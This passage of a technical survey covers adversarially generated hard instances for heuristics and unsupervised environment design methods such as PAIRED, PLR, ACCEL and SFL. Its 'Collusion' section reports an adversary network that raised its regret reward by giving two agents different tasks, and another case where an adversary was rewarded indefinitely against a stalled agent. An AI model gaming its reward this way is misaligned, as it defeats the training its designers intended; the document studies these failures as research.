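The bin-packing result can be checked by hand. Best Fit puts each arriving item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. The adversary picks the sizes, but the items arrive in random order. After editing, the instance has bins of capacity m(m + 1), m items of size m + 1, and m + 1 items of size m. For m = 6, the capacity is 42, and there are six items of size 7 and seven of size 6. The best packing uses two bins, one for each size, and fills both exactly. No mixture of 6s and 7s adds up to 42, so if Best Fit mixes the sizes in a bin, it needs a third. It avoids this in only 8 of the 1,716 possible arrival patterns. Best Fit therefore uses almost three bins on average, about 1.498 times the optimum, and this ratio approaches 1.5 as m grows.

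The same instance is harmless to a packer that can sort the items by size first, since it would fill one bin with 7s and the other with 6s. The clustering bound of 1.618, by contrast, applies to every hierarchical method, even one with unlimited computing time. A *hierarchical clustering* starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. The bound covers all such methods because the score uses the best possible hierarchy, comparing it with the best grouping at each number of groups and taking the worst ratio.

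The Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm for the knapsack problem adds items one at a time and keeps a list of every packing that no other packing beats on both size and value. It is fast if the list stays small. The knapsack score is the length of the longest intermediate list divided by the length of the final one, and it had never exceeded a small constant in earlier examples. The language model found an instance with a score of 647. By replacing repeated items with powers of two, the researchers turned it into a family whose score grows faster than any power of the number of items. This proved that the algorithm's running time can't be bounded by any polynomial in the lengths of its input and output.

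The gasoline problem is to place fuel canisters along a circular route so that a car can complete it with the smallest possible tank. Researchers had conjectured that a certain rounding algorithm never needs more than twice the optimal capacity. On one instance of a three-dimensional version, the algorithm needed a capacity of 186, while the optimum was 40. The measured trend suggests that the ratio approaches 6 in three dimensions, but Nikoleit and colleagues could not prove this, and larger instances quickly became too big to compute.

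Plain local search also scored above the earlier bound on three of the four problems, so the language model deserves only part of the credit for these results. Its clearest contribution was to produce instances with a recognizable structure. In bin packing, the model's program repeated two sizes many times, which made the pattern easy to spot and generalize, while the local search produced a list of thirteen unrelated sizes. The starting program mattered more than the strength of the model. A search that started from the best published bin-packing construction soon stagnated, while one that started from a trivial loop kept improving. In one test, the smaller of two OpenAI models found slightly better instances than the larger one. The method also failed on several problems, including *k*-means clustering, where it found no useful bound.

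Ajwani, Carroll and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar limit in *Towards Learning-Guided Discovery of Extremal Geometric Constructions*. One of their problems is to hit every square in a collection of unit squares with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible. The score is the true minimum divided by the answer to an easier version that allows fractions of lines. Computing it requires an exact solver, so the system first ranks candidates with an estimate that takes less computation. The system alternates between making small edits and generating new candidates with a neural network trained on the best instances so far. It raised the best known ratio from 1.5 to 20/13 (about 1.54), then stopped improving long before its time ran out. After the researchers supplied a staircase-shaped construction to build on, it reached 14/9 (about 1.56). Earlier work had conjectured that the true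 limit is about 1.64. If so, harder instances exist that the search didn't reach, and its plateau was a poor guide to how high the ratio can go.

### Generators and solvers that evolve together

All these searches look for instances that are hard for a fixed target. If a designer is also improving the heuristic, a fixed set of hard instances can become less useful, because a new heuristic may fail in ways that those instances don't test. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* describes experiments that generated adversarial instances only for the starting heuristic and reused them to evaluate all its successors.

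*ACEvo* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) evolves both a population of programs that generate instances and a population of programs that guide a solver. In each of 20 rounds, it runs the solvers on instances from all the generators. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rewrites the solver programs using the hardest instances so far, and rewrites the generators to exploit weaknesses in the current solvers. The system also writes notes on why each change helped or hurt, and adds them to later prompts. Selection favors strong solvers and generators that produce hard instances, but keeps some variety in both populations.

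In the main TSP experiments, the evolved program scores the links between cities. These scores guide *guided local search*, a standard method that repeatedly improves a tour and penalizes links that seem bad. The comparison includes the human-designed KGLS and two earlier language-model systems, FunSearch and ReEvo. The numbers are average optimality gaps in percent, and "hard" refers to instances from ACEvo's own generator.

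| Solver | 500 cities, standard | 500 cities, hard | 1,000 cities, standard | 1,000 cities, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 0.99 | 13.26 | 2.41 | 9.05 |
| KGLS | 1.11 | 10.44 | 1.65 | 7.79 |
| ReEvo | 1.03 | 10.44 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| ACEvo | 1.06 | 8.08 | 1.66 | 7.67 |

The generator made 500-city maps about ten times harder for KGLS and ReEvo, even though it had evolved against other solvers. The difficulty therefore carries over from one solver to another. But these solvers all steer guided local search, so they may share its weaknesses. The table doesn't show whether the maps would also be harder for an unrelated method.

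ACEvo's lead on the hard maps is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because its solver evolved against the same process that produced those maps. At 1,000 cities, its lead over KGLS is about 0.1 percentage points. TSPLIB, a long-established collection of TSP instances, is a fairer test, and ACEvo had the lowest gap or tied for it on most maps there. On one map with 1,748 cities, its gap was 1.14%, against 1.57% for the next best system. Duan and colleagues describe ACEvo as consistently the best, but their results include exceptions, such as a 439-city map where ReEvo's gap was 0.13% and ACEvo's was 0.60%.

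Training on hard maps hardly hurt the solver on ordinary ones. On the standard maps, ACEvo stayed within 0.13 percentage points of the best system at every size from 400 to 1,000 cities. The adversary also seems to help on hard maps, since removing the adversarial feedback raised the solver's average gap there from 8.1% to 11.4% over ten runs.

### Instances that separate two heuristics

MOSAIC, built by Gungordu and colleagues, keeps a grid of instance features like those in instance space analysis, rather than looking for one heuristic that does well everywhere. Each filled cell holds up to three instances, the heuristic that does best on them, and notes on what works there.

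In each round, the system picks pairs of heuristics that do well in distant parts of the grid. A language model reads the two programs and writes a function that creates and alters instances. An evolutionary loop uses this function to search for instances on which the first heuristic's solution is as much worse than the second's as possible, and then for the reverse. The loop scores each instance by comparing the two heuristics directly, so it never has to compute the optimum. Next, the system fits a small decision tree to find which features predict the winner. It stores the instances and notes in the matching cells, and the language model uses the notes to write new heuristics.

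On 50-city maps, with the same budget of 5,000 heuristic runs as before, MOSAIC's instances filled 33% of the feature grid, compared with 25% for the best earlier method. Gungordu and colleagues measured difficulty with five simple tour-building rules, whose average gap was 182% on MOSAIC's instances and 148% on the earlier method's. The evolutionary loop was essential to the higher gap, which averaged only 141% when the language model wrote the instances in a single call.

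A single rule accounts for much of that difficulty, however. The difference between the worst and best gaps averaged 744 percentage points, so the worst rule's gap must have averaged at least 744%. The five gaps average 182%, or about 910% in total, which leaves an average of at most 42% for each of the other four rules. One of the five rules always travels to the *farthest* unvisited city, which is a very poor way to build a short tour. MOSAIC's instances separate heuristics, as intended, but the 182% average is a poor measure of how hard they are for a sensible heuristic.

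At the end, MOSAIC picks a small portfolio of heuristics with different strengths, runs them all on each new problem and keeps the best answer. A portfolio can be robust even if each heuristic has serious weaknesses, as long as they don't share them. On 200-city test maps, MOSAIC's top three heuristics had an average gap of 12.2%, compared with 15.2% for the top three from the best competing system and 27.8% for always visiting the nearest city. For these runs, MOSAIC used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and had trained only on 50-city maps.

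The knapsack results were less one-sided. With 50 items, the top three evolved heuristics combined reached a gap of 0.18%, compared with 0.57% for the greedy density rule. Although the greedy rule fails badly on two well-chosen items, it did better on ordinary knapsacks with 500 items, reaching a gap of 0.14% compared with 0.18% for the evolved heuristics.

Gungordu and colleagues also tested how much the evolved instances contributed. When they trained only on the original instances, the average gap on ordinary test maps rose from 9.6% to 10.2%, so the evolved instances helped a little. Removing the step that adapts heuristics to neglected regions raised the gap much more, to 15.3%.

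### Better on average, worse on some inputs

A heuristic's average performance can improve while its results on some ordinary inputs get worse. Karimi and colleagues tested this on a task that resembles a knapsack problem with hidden items. Requests for computing time arrive one by one, and a heuristic must accept or reject each one without knowing how many more will come. The baseline accepts requests in order of arrival until capacity runs out. Claude Opus 5 wrote replacement heuristics, which the researchers tested on real request streams from Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

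Heuristics selected for their average improvement beat the baseline by 30% but did worse than it on 7.5% of the streams. With an attacker that searched the real streams for difficult ones to train on, the average improvement rose to 39%, and the share of streams with worse results to 10.4%. The five runs without the attacker varied a lot, so the attacker may not have caused the increase in worse results, but it clearly didn't eliminate them.

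The failures were mostly on short streams. The heuristics rejected low-value requests to save capacity for better ones, which works well on a long stream but leaves capacity unused if the stream ends early. Even after difficult streams were added, the search still ranked heuristics by their average performance, so large gains on long streams could outweigh serious losses on short ones.

The researchers' own method, TAILOR, changes the score. Write H for the baseline's cost on a stream, H′ for the new heuristic's cost, and Δ = H′ − H for the difference. TAILOR minimizes the average of the worst 5% of the values of Δ. This also controls the gap from the optimum, because

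H′ − OPT = (H − OPT) + Δ,

and the worst-5% average of a sum is never more than the sum of the worst-5% averages. If that average is negative for Δ, the new heuristic must have a smaller worst-5% gap than the baseline, and nobody has to compute OPT to know it. With this score, the new heuristics did worse than the baseline on fewer than 0.01% of the streams. In exchange, the average improvement dropped to 12%.

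## What the environment designer is rewarded for: failure, regret and PAIRED

The designer's reward determines whether the agent gets levels it can learn from. A maze designer rewarded only for the agent's low score can earn that reward by making the goal unreachable. A search for hard travelling-salesman maps avoids this problem by comparing the heuristic's tour with the shortest one, so a map doesn't score higher just because every tour on it is long.

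Dennis and colleagues named the general task *unsupervised environment design* (UED). A rule, written Λ, takes the agent's current policy π and returns a probability distribution Λ(π) over settings of the environment's free parameters. The agent trains on levels drawn from this distribution, its policy changes, and the rule returns a new distribution. Some parameters, such as the forces on a simulated robot, can vary during an attempt, in which case a level is a sequence of settings. The developer decides which parameters are free but does not pick the training levels by hand.

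### Three rules for choosing levels

Decision theorists have long studied choices in which someone can list the possible situations but has no probabilities for them. Dennis and colleagues match three classic principles for such *decisions under ignorance* to three ways of generating levels:

- The *principle of insufficient reason*, which they credit to Laplace, treats all situations as equally likely and picks the option with the best average. Domain randomization does the same with levels.
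- *Maximin*, from Abraham Wald, picks the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. It corresponds to an adversary that always gives the agent the level where its return is lowest.
- *Minimax regret*, from Leonard Savage, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. It corresponds to an adversary that looks for the level with the highest regret, which is the best achievable return minus the agent's return.

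Suppose there are only three levels:

| Level | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hard but solvable | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Domain randomization picks each level a third of the time, whatever the agent's returns are. The failure-maximizing adversary picks the impossible level every time, and the agent learns nothing there because every policy gets 0. *COvolve* (2026), a system in which language models write both the environments and the policies, describes such an adversary as a distribution with all its weight on one point. The regret-maximizing adversary picks the hard level, where the agent has the most to gain. If training raises the agent's return on that level to 0.95, its regret there falls to 0.05, and the adversary switches to the easy level.

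If the best achievable return were 1 on every level, an adversary that minimizes the agent's return and one that maximizes its regret would choose the same level. Their choices can differ only when the best achievable return varies between levels. A developer who can limit the adversary to levels where it is similar may therefore not need regret.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the link to decision theory extends beyond these three principles to almost any sensible ranking of policies. For each such ranking, there is a Λ that reproduces it when policies are ranked by their average return on the levels Λ assigns to them. The main condition is that the ranking never prefers a policy whose best result is worse than another policy's worst result. Choosing a rule for generating levels therefore means choosing what counts as a good policy.

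### What minimax regret guarantees

Dennis and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives conditions under which minimax regret always chooses a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. There are three premises:

1. Every return counts as either a success or a failure, and every success is worth more than any failure.
2. The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns among successes, and also larger than the spread among failures.
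3. Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

The proof compares each policy's regret with the gap, C. The policy in the third premise succeeds on every solvable level, so its regret there is at most the spread among successes, which is less than C. On an unsolvable level, its regret is at most the spread among failures, which is also less than C. Its largest regret is therefore below C. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so it can't have the smallest maximum regret.

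Maximin has no such guarantee. Suppose there are two levels and only the first is solvable. A cautious policy scores 0 on both, while a bolder one scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin picks the cautious policy because its worst score is 0 rather than −1, and so fails the only solvable level. Minimax regret picks the bolder policy because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the cautious policy.

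Maximizing average return can also favor policies that fail on some levels. In an example with five levels, a steady policy gets 75, a success, on all of them. Five other policies each get 100 on four levels and fail with 0 on a different fifth level. If the levels are equally likely, each of these five policies averages 80 and beats the steady policy. Changing the probabilities doesn't help. On every level, the five policies' returns average 80, so at least one of them beats the steady policy under any fixed distribution. The steady policy has a maximum regret of 25, against 100 for each of the others, so it is the minimax regret choice.

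The premises are demanding, and the reward in Dennis and colleagues' own mazes violates the second. An agent that reaches the goal at step M out of a maximum of T gets 1 − 0.9·M/T, and an agent that fails gets 0. Successes therefore differ by up to about 0.9, while the gap between failure and the slowest success is only 0.1. Suppose one agent eventually reaches every goal but in one maze spends 220 of its 250 steps looking for a goal that was nearby. It gets about 0.2 in that maze, for a regret of almost 0.8. Another agent never solves a long maze where the shortest route is worth 0.7, so its regret is only 0.7. If these are their largest regrets, the agent that fails ranks higher under minimax regret. The third premise is also uncertain in these mazes, because an agent that sees only nearby squares may run out of time before it finds the goal.

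Most later work on UED still uses regret as its target, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies it to agents that may learn the wrong goal.

### PAIRED, step by step

Computing regret exactly requires the best achievable return on every level, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three neural networks together. The *protagonist* is the agent the developer wants to use. The *antagonist* is another agent that plays the same levels, and the *adversary* builds them. Each round goes as follows:

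1. The adversary generates a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each make several attempts at it.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the adversary and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to decrease it.

If the goal is unreachable, both agents get 0 and the adversary gains nothing. It gains only from levels that the antagonist solves at least once and the protagonist often fails.

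Using the antagonist's best attempt makes the regret estimate more realistic, because one lucky success is enough to show that the level is solvable. Suppose each agent has a 50% chance of solving a level on each of four attempts, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The difference between their mean returns would be 0 on average, although the protagonist's true regret is 0.5. But the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, so the estimate using its best attempt averages about 0.44.

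The adversary's reward also favors starting with easy levels. When faster solutions receive more reward and the protagonist fails two levels, the one the antagonist solves in 20 steps yields more regret than the one it solves in 60. The adversary therefore gets the most reward from the easiest level that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve that level, the adversary has to find a harder one. PAIRED is meant to produce a curriculum this way, without anyone setting a difficulty schedule.

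In the maze experiments, the adversary places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks on a 13-by-13 grid. It sees the whole grid and receives random numbers that let it vary its designs. In another version, the adversary went through the grid square by square and could fill as many squares as it liked. Agents trained that way learned to solve mazes with shortest paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the chosen version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained adversary mostly produced impossible mazes, so the agents learned nothing and the adversary received no regret to learn from.

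The fourth step is also not fully settled. Both agents solved more complex mazes when they were trained on the ordinary maze reward and only the adversary was trained on regret. Regret is a noisy reward for an agent because it depends on the other agent's luck, which the first agent can't observe. However, the researchers used agents trained on regret for the tests on new mazes.

### When the antagonist is not good enough

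The theoretical case for PAIRED depends on Theorem 2, which assumes that the three networks have reached a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The theorem also assumes that the adversary and the antagonist could not increase regret even by changing together. The two then count as a single player whose gain is the protagonist's loss, so the game is zero-sum. By the minimax theorem, the protagonist's largest regret is then as small as possible.

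The assumption that the adversary and antagonist change together is essential. Suppose neither the protagonist nor the antagonist ever moves, and the adversary builds only impossible mazes. Neither agent can gain by learning to move, since no maze has a reachable goal, and the adversary can't gain by building solvable mazes, since the antagonist wouldn't solve them. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the protagonist is useless. The adversary and antagonist could escape it by changing together, but in practice each network learns separately.

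Without assuming coordination, Dennis and colleagues prove the weaker result that, at a Nash equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so at equilibrium the measured regret is at most zero on the levels the adversary chooses. If it were positive on any other level, the adversary would switch to that level. The value of this guarantee depends entirely on the antagonist. In the three-level example, suppose the antagonist gets 0.2 on the hard level, the same as the protagonist, and 0.95 on the easy one. The measured regret is then 0 on the hard level and 0.05 on the easy one, so the adversary picks the easy level, even though the protagonist's true regret is eight times larger on the hard one.

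Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that training probably doesn't reach an equilibrium. The 2020 analysis treats the game as a finite table of policies, but PAIRED adjusts the weights of neural networks in small steps. The objective is neither convex in the agent's weights nor concave in the adversary's, so the minimax theorem doesn't apply and gradient training has no general guarantee of converging.

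One proposal is a simpler adversary that adjusts only the probabilities of levels on a fixed list. It gets a bonus for spreading its probabilities out and learns much faster than the agent. With these changes, training provably gets close to a point where neither side can improve much by a small step. This guarantee covers only the levels on the list and is local, so a very different policy might still do better. The practical version relaxes some of the proof's assumptions because this improves performance. It beat earlier methods in two of three test environments.

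### The 2020 experiments and a later check

Dennis and colleagues trained each method five times and gave every trained agent ten trials on each test maze. PAIRED agents solved 40% of trials on Labyrinth and 18% on Maze, the two hand-built tests on which domain randomization scored 0%. Agents trained against the failure-maximizing adversary solved 10% and 0%. Only PAIRED kept generating levels with longer solvable paths as training continued. Training populations of agents and failure-maximizing adversaries together, which was meant to approximate an earlier system called POET, produced agents that learned to solve mazes no more complex than those solved by agents trained with domain randomization.

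The locomotion experiment used a simulated one-legged hopper. The adversary applied extra twisting forces to its joints, and the limit on these forces rose from a tenth of the hopper's own strength to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, the failure-maximizing adversary could make the task impossible, and the hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there. The PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable. The PAIRED policy also coped better with later changes to the hopper's mass and friction than the policy trained against the failure-maximizing adversary.

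Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the 2020 maze experiments gave the PAIRED adversary 50 blocks per maze but domain randomization only 25. When they gave both methods 50 blocks, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization, which solved most of the test mazes almost every time after about 500 million steps. Random mazes with that many blocks already contained enough structure to train a capable agent.

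With 25 blocks and 250 million steps for every method, the mean return over eight test mazes was 0.4 for domain randomization, 0.2 for PAIRED and 0.0 for the failure-maximizing adversary. Regret still looks like a better reward for a designer than failure, but the maze results no longer show that PAIRED's learned designer beats random levels. Michael Dennis was a joint lead author of both this paper and the 2020 one.

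### An antagonist that stops improving

*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) tested PAIRED on a harder problem. The adversary builds websites from 40 kinds of components, such as text boxes, menus and buttons, and the agents have to log in, fill in forms or book flights. PAIRED failed to learn. Early in training, both agents did about equally badly, so the measured regret was close to zero and gave the adversary little training signal. A similar problem arises later if the antagonist gets stuck in a *local optimum*, where no small change to its policy helps, because the protagonist then only has to match it to bring the regret to zero.

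Their repair drops the fixed roles. On each website, whichever agent does better counts as the antagonist. If the two returns are Rᴬ and Rᴾ, the new estimate is

max(Rᴬ, Rᴾ) − ½(Rᴬ + Rᴾ) = ½|Rᴬ − Rᴾ|.

The adversary's reward is positive whenever the two agents perform differently, so the adversary can learn from either one's success. Both agents train on the ordinary reward, and each in turn can set a higher standard for the other.

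The estimate is still close to zero when both agents fail completely. For example, on a shopping site where only one of many buttons leads to the account page, both agents mostly collect the same small penalties. Gur and colleagues therefore added a budget term, which pushes the adversary to use fewer components while the better agent's return is negative and more once it is positive. With both changes, agents completed more than 80% of the easiest test tasks, on websites they had not trained on.

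It is unclear how far this repair carries over to other tasks. Dennis and colleagues had already tried flexible roles in their mazes, and also a population of agents whose best performer served as the antagonist. Both variants did worse than ordinary PAIRED but better than domain randomization and the failure-maximizing adversary on the difficult test mazes. The researchers suspect that the adversary coordinates less well with an antagonist that keeps changing. Flexible roles may help most when a fixed antagonist learns almost nothing, as happened on the websites.

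### Collusion

The adversary and the antagonist are supposed to cooperate to find levels that are solvable but hard for the protagonist. The adversary can also increase the measured regret by giving the protagonist and antagonist different tasks. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected behavior in machine learning, describes an attempt to use PAIRED in a robotics simulation where the adversary could change a joint's resistance while an agent was performing the task. The adversary applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist. The measured regret rose, but it no longer compared two agents on the same level, and the training failed.

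The researchers never established how the adversary told the agents apart. The two may have begun to move differently, which would have let the adversary recognize each by its position and motion. The antagonist might also have learned to return to positions that identified it.

The published hopper experiment ruled this out by showing the adversary only the time step and applying the same forces to both agents. In the mazes, the adversary finishes building before either agent moves. Hiding the robot from the hopper adversary also weakens it, because the adversary can't time its pushes for when the robot is about to fall.

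### A protagonist left behind

Even when both agents get the same level, the adversary can gain reward from a protagonist that has stopped learning. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a car-racing game where the adversary draws each track by placing 12 points. The adversary found tracks that the antagonist drove well and the protagonist drove badly, and the protagonist never caught up. The tracks then became simpler, because the antagonist outperformed the protagonist even on simple ones. After five million training steps, the protagonist still could not drive around plain round tracks, although the antagonist used the same learning algorithm and had trained on the same tracks.

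The argument for an automatic curriculum assumes that the protagonist eventually learns to solve the easiest level it fails. Here the protagonist didn't, so the adversary could be rewarded indefinitely for the same kind of track. The adversary's reward stayed high throughout, so a high reward is a poor sign that training is going well.

In mazes, the usual problem was that the adversary settled on a narrow set of nearly empty designs. Learning is hard for it because it receives a single reward after placing dozens of blocks and has little way of telling which ones mattered. The two agents also keep changing, so a maze that produced a high reward earlier may produce little now.

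Mediratta and colleagues tested two main repairs. The first gives the adversary and both agents an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping their choices varied. The second trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist's choice of actions while still learning from its own reward. In a two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist. The table compares these repairs with the best replay method tested on each task. Replay methods store useful randomly generated levels, or altered copies of them, and train on them again. The imitation column gives the better result of the one-way and two-way versions.

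| Test | PAIRED | Entropy bonus | Entropy bonus and imitation | Replay method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: mean return on 20 Formula One tracks | 26 | 498 | 641 | 531 |
| Mazes: share solved after training with 25 blocks | 24% | 45% | 59% | 64% |
| Mazes: share solved after training with 0 to 60 blocks | 21% | 52% | 47% | 61% |

The entropy bonus accounts for most of the improvement. Imitation helped greatly in racing, where the protagonist had fallen behind, but its effect depended on the task and on which agent imitated the other. Two-way imitation gave the best racing result, but in the 25-block mazes it lowered the success rate from the 45% achieved with the entropy bonus alone to 39%. Imitation also shrinks the gap between the agents regardless of how well either performs, which could hide regret from the adversary.

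These scores probably overstate the repaired versions' performance somewhat, because the researchers tuned the settings on three of the 20 tracks and three of the 12 mazes used in the final test. They also found a stronger combination for mazes, which solved 79% of trials, compared with 75% for the best replay method in the same ten-run comparison, though the margin is small enough to be chance. This version replaced the learned adversary with random edits to existing mazes and used the two agents only for scoring the results and for imitation, so the best maze result apparently did not need the learned designer, PAIRED's most distinctive part.

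The antagonist is costly as well, since it is a second agent to train. *PACE* (2026) presents replay as a response to this inefficiency.

As environments grow, random generation becomes less likely to produce the levels that matter. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, studied mazes with a key and a locked door, where only a small share of random layouts force the agent to fetch the key. Their generator, DEGen, has no antagonist and estimates regret from the learner's own attempts. It creates each part of the maze just before the agent sees it, so it can be rewarded for each part according to what the agent does next, instead of once for the whole maze.

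In ordinary 13-by-13 mazes, DEGen matched the replay methods, while a learned generator that built the whole maze in advance did much worse than every other method. In mazes with the key and door, DEGen did best, and by a wide margin when the training mazes grew to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. Training with DEGen took about four times as long as training with replay. DEGen also requires knowing which parts of the level the agent is about to see, which is simple on a grid but much harder in a three-dimensional game or for a real robot.

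## Estimating regret, and training that stalls when regret cannot fall

PAIRED estimates regret with a second agent. Replay methods save a lot of computing time by estimating it from the learner's own attempts, but if the estimate is poor, the agent can spend much of its training on levels from which it learns nothing.

### Two scores based on the learner's predictions

Many reinforcement-learning agents learn a *value function*, V, alongside their policy. At each step it predicts the return the agent will get from that point on. The error in this prediction at step t is

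δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ),

where rₜ is the reward and oₜ is what the agent observes. The error is positive when the step went better than predicted. Jiang and colleagues describe two ways of turning these predictions into a regret estimate for an attempt of T steps:

- *Positive value loss* (PVL) adds up the errors from each step onward, counts any negative total as zero, and averages the results: (1/T) Σₜ max(Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0). The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count.
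- *Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) takes R_max, the highest return the agent has ever had on the level, and averages its distance from the predictions: (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ)).

Suppose the goal is reachable, reaching it gives a reward of 0.9, and the value function predicts 0.5 throughout the attempt. With γ and λ set to 1, each sum of errors equals the final return minus the prediction.

| Latest attempt | Best return so far | PVL | MaxMC |
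|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Failure | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Failure | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

An agent that never solves this level has a regret of 0.9, the largest possible, yet both proxies give the level their lowest scores in that case (last row). They can give a level a high score only after the agent has solved it at least once. This keeps impossible levels out of training, but it also tends to keep out solvable levels that the agent has never solved.

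### Replaying and editing levels

These scores are mostly used in Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), a method from *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020). PLR keeps a buffer of high-scoring levels. Before each attempt it either draws a new random level or replays one from the buffer, with probabilities

P_replay = (1 − ρ)·P_S + ρ·P_C.

P_S favors levels with high scores, while P_C favors levels the agent has not played for a long time, since their scores may be out of date. Later studies often set ρ to 0.3. The original score was the average absolute prediction error, which Jiang and colleagues replaced with the regret proxies because it can push training toward policies with highly variable returns.

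They also proved that training on the new random levels weakens the robustness guarantee. Let p be the share of training on replayed levels, which are chosen to maximize regret, and let returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. At equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the best possible. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half the levels are replays, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. The bound falls to 0.1 at 95% replay and to zero at 100%.

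*Robust PLR* therefore trains only on replayed levels. The agent still plays new random levels, but only to score them, so it learns from less data. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, this version transferred better to human-designed mazes and racetracks. The guarantee, however, assumes that the buffer holds the levels with the highest true regret.

PLR can only replay levels that the random generator produces. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which also edits levels. In mazes it starts from empty rooms. After the agent trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding a block or moving the goal. The agent then plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL stores the level if its PVL is high. This works if small edits usually change regret only a little,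 so that levels similar to a useful one tend to be useful too.

Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL soon produced mazes with more blocks and longer solutions than the other methods. Parker-Holder and colleagues then tested the agents on mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than any in training. ACCEL agents solved 53% of them, PLR agents solved 25%, and agents trained with other methods failed. The successful agents had learned to roughly follow the left-hand wall, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected. In a walking task with eight terrain settings, ACCEL reached almost 75% of the best possible score, nearly three times PLR's result. Many random terrains in this task were too hard for the agent to learn from, and some agents ended up standing still without falling over.

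### Buffers full of solved levels

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked whether the proxies pick out levels on which the agent can still improve. They used JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot steers toward a goal using laser distance readings. For the best agent trained with PLR and MaxMC, they collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 and compared the proxies' scores on them.

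Their target was *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is now the agent's success rate on a level. The factor p is the chance that the agent succeeds and can learn from that success, and 1 − p is its room for improvement. The table compares learnability with true regret for a solvable level where the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Success rate | True regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
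| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but with so much noise that levels the agent always solved could score as high as levels it was still learning. Rutherford and colleagues conclude that the proxies track success rate instead of regret. They suspect the value function is the cause, because it predicts poorly when the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

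The contents of the buffers are better evidence than the correlations, which are modest. The agent's average success rate on stored levels was about 85% with PLR and 94% to 97% with ACCEL. Average learnability was only 0.01 to 0.02, out of a possible 0.25. If the PLR agent had solved every stored level 85% of the time, learnability would have been about 0.13. So the buffer must have held mostly levels that the agent nearly always solved, plus a smaller number that it almost never solved, and the agent can learn little from either kind.

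Their alternative, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), doesn't use the value function. By default, the agent tries 5,000 random levels after every 50 training updates, and SFL keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). Half of each training batch then comes from these levels and half from new random ones. The extra attempts take computing time, so in the single-robot version of JaxNav the researchers gave SFL fewer training updates to match ACCEL's total computing time.

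To test robustness, "No Regrets" drew 10,000 random solvable levels, ran each agent ten times on each, and picked out the small percentage on which it did worst. It then ran the agent again on those levels, because some would have looked hard only through bad luck. In single-robot JaxNav, all methods had similar average success rates, but SFL did better on its worst levels than the other methods did on theirs. SFL also did better with several robots, where PLR and ACCEL had failed to beat domain randomization. In ordinary mazes, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed tests, and SFL did better only on the worst random levels. These tests cover only levels that a random generator produces, so an adversary that builds its own levels could still find worse ones.

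When Rutherford and colleagues restricted training to solvable levels and scored each by 1 − p, which is close to true regret, the agent did as well as with SFL, so the experiments don't count against regret itself. Without that restriction the agent did badly, because an impossible level has p = 0 and gets the top score. Learnability avoids impossible levels without anyone having to identify them, but it also gives zero to every solvable level the agent always fails, so the agent has to learn enough from easier levels to start solving those sometimes. SFL in this form is also limited to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure.

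PVL remains in use. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) arranges levels in a graph from easier to harder and uses PVL to decide where to train more. The method moves on from a level once the agent's average return there passes a threshold, so a high PVL score alone can't keep a solved level in training.

### Scoring the attempts that went wrong

PVL discards attempts that went worse than predicted, although hard levels tend to produce exactly those. Mead and colleagues built a regret estimate from them, called Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA). For each step t it looks n steps ahead and computes

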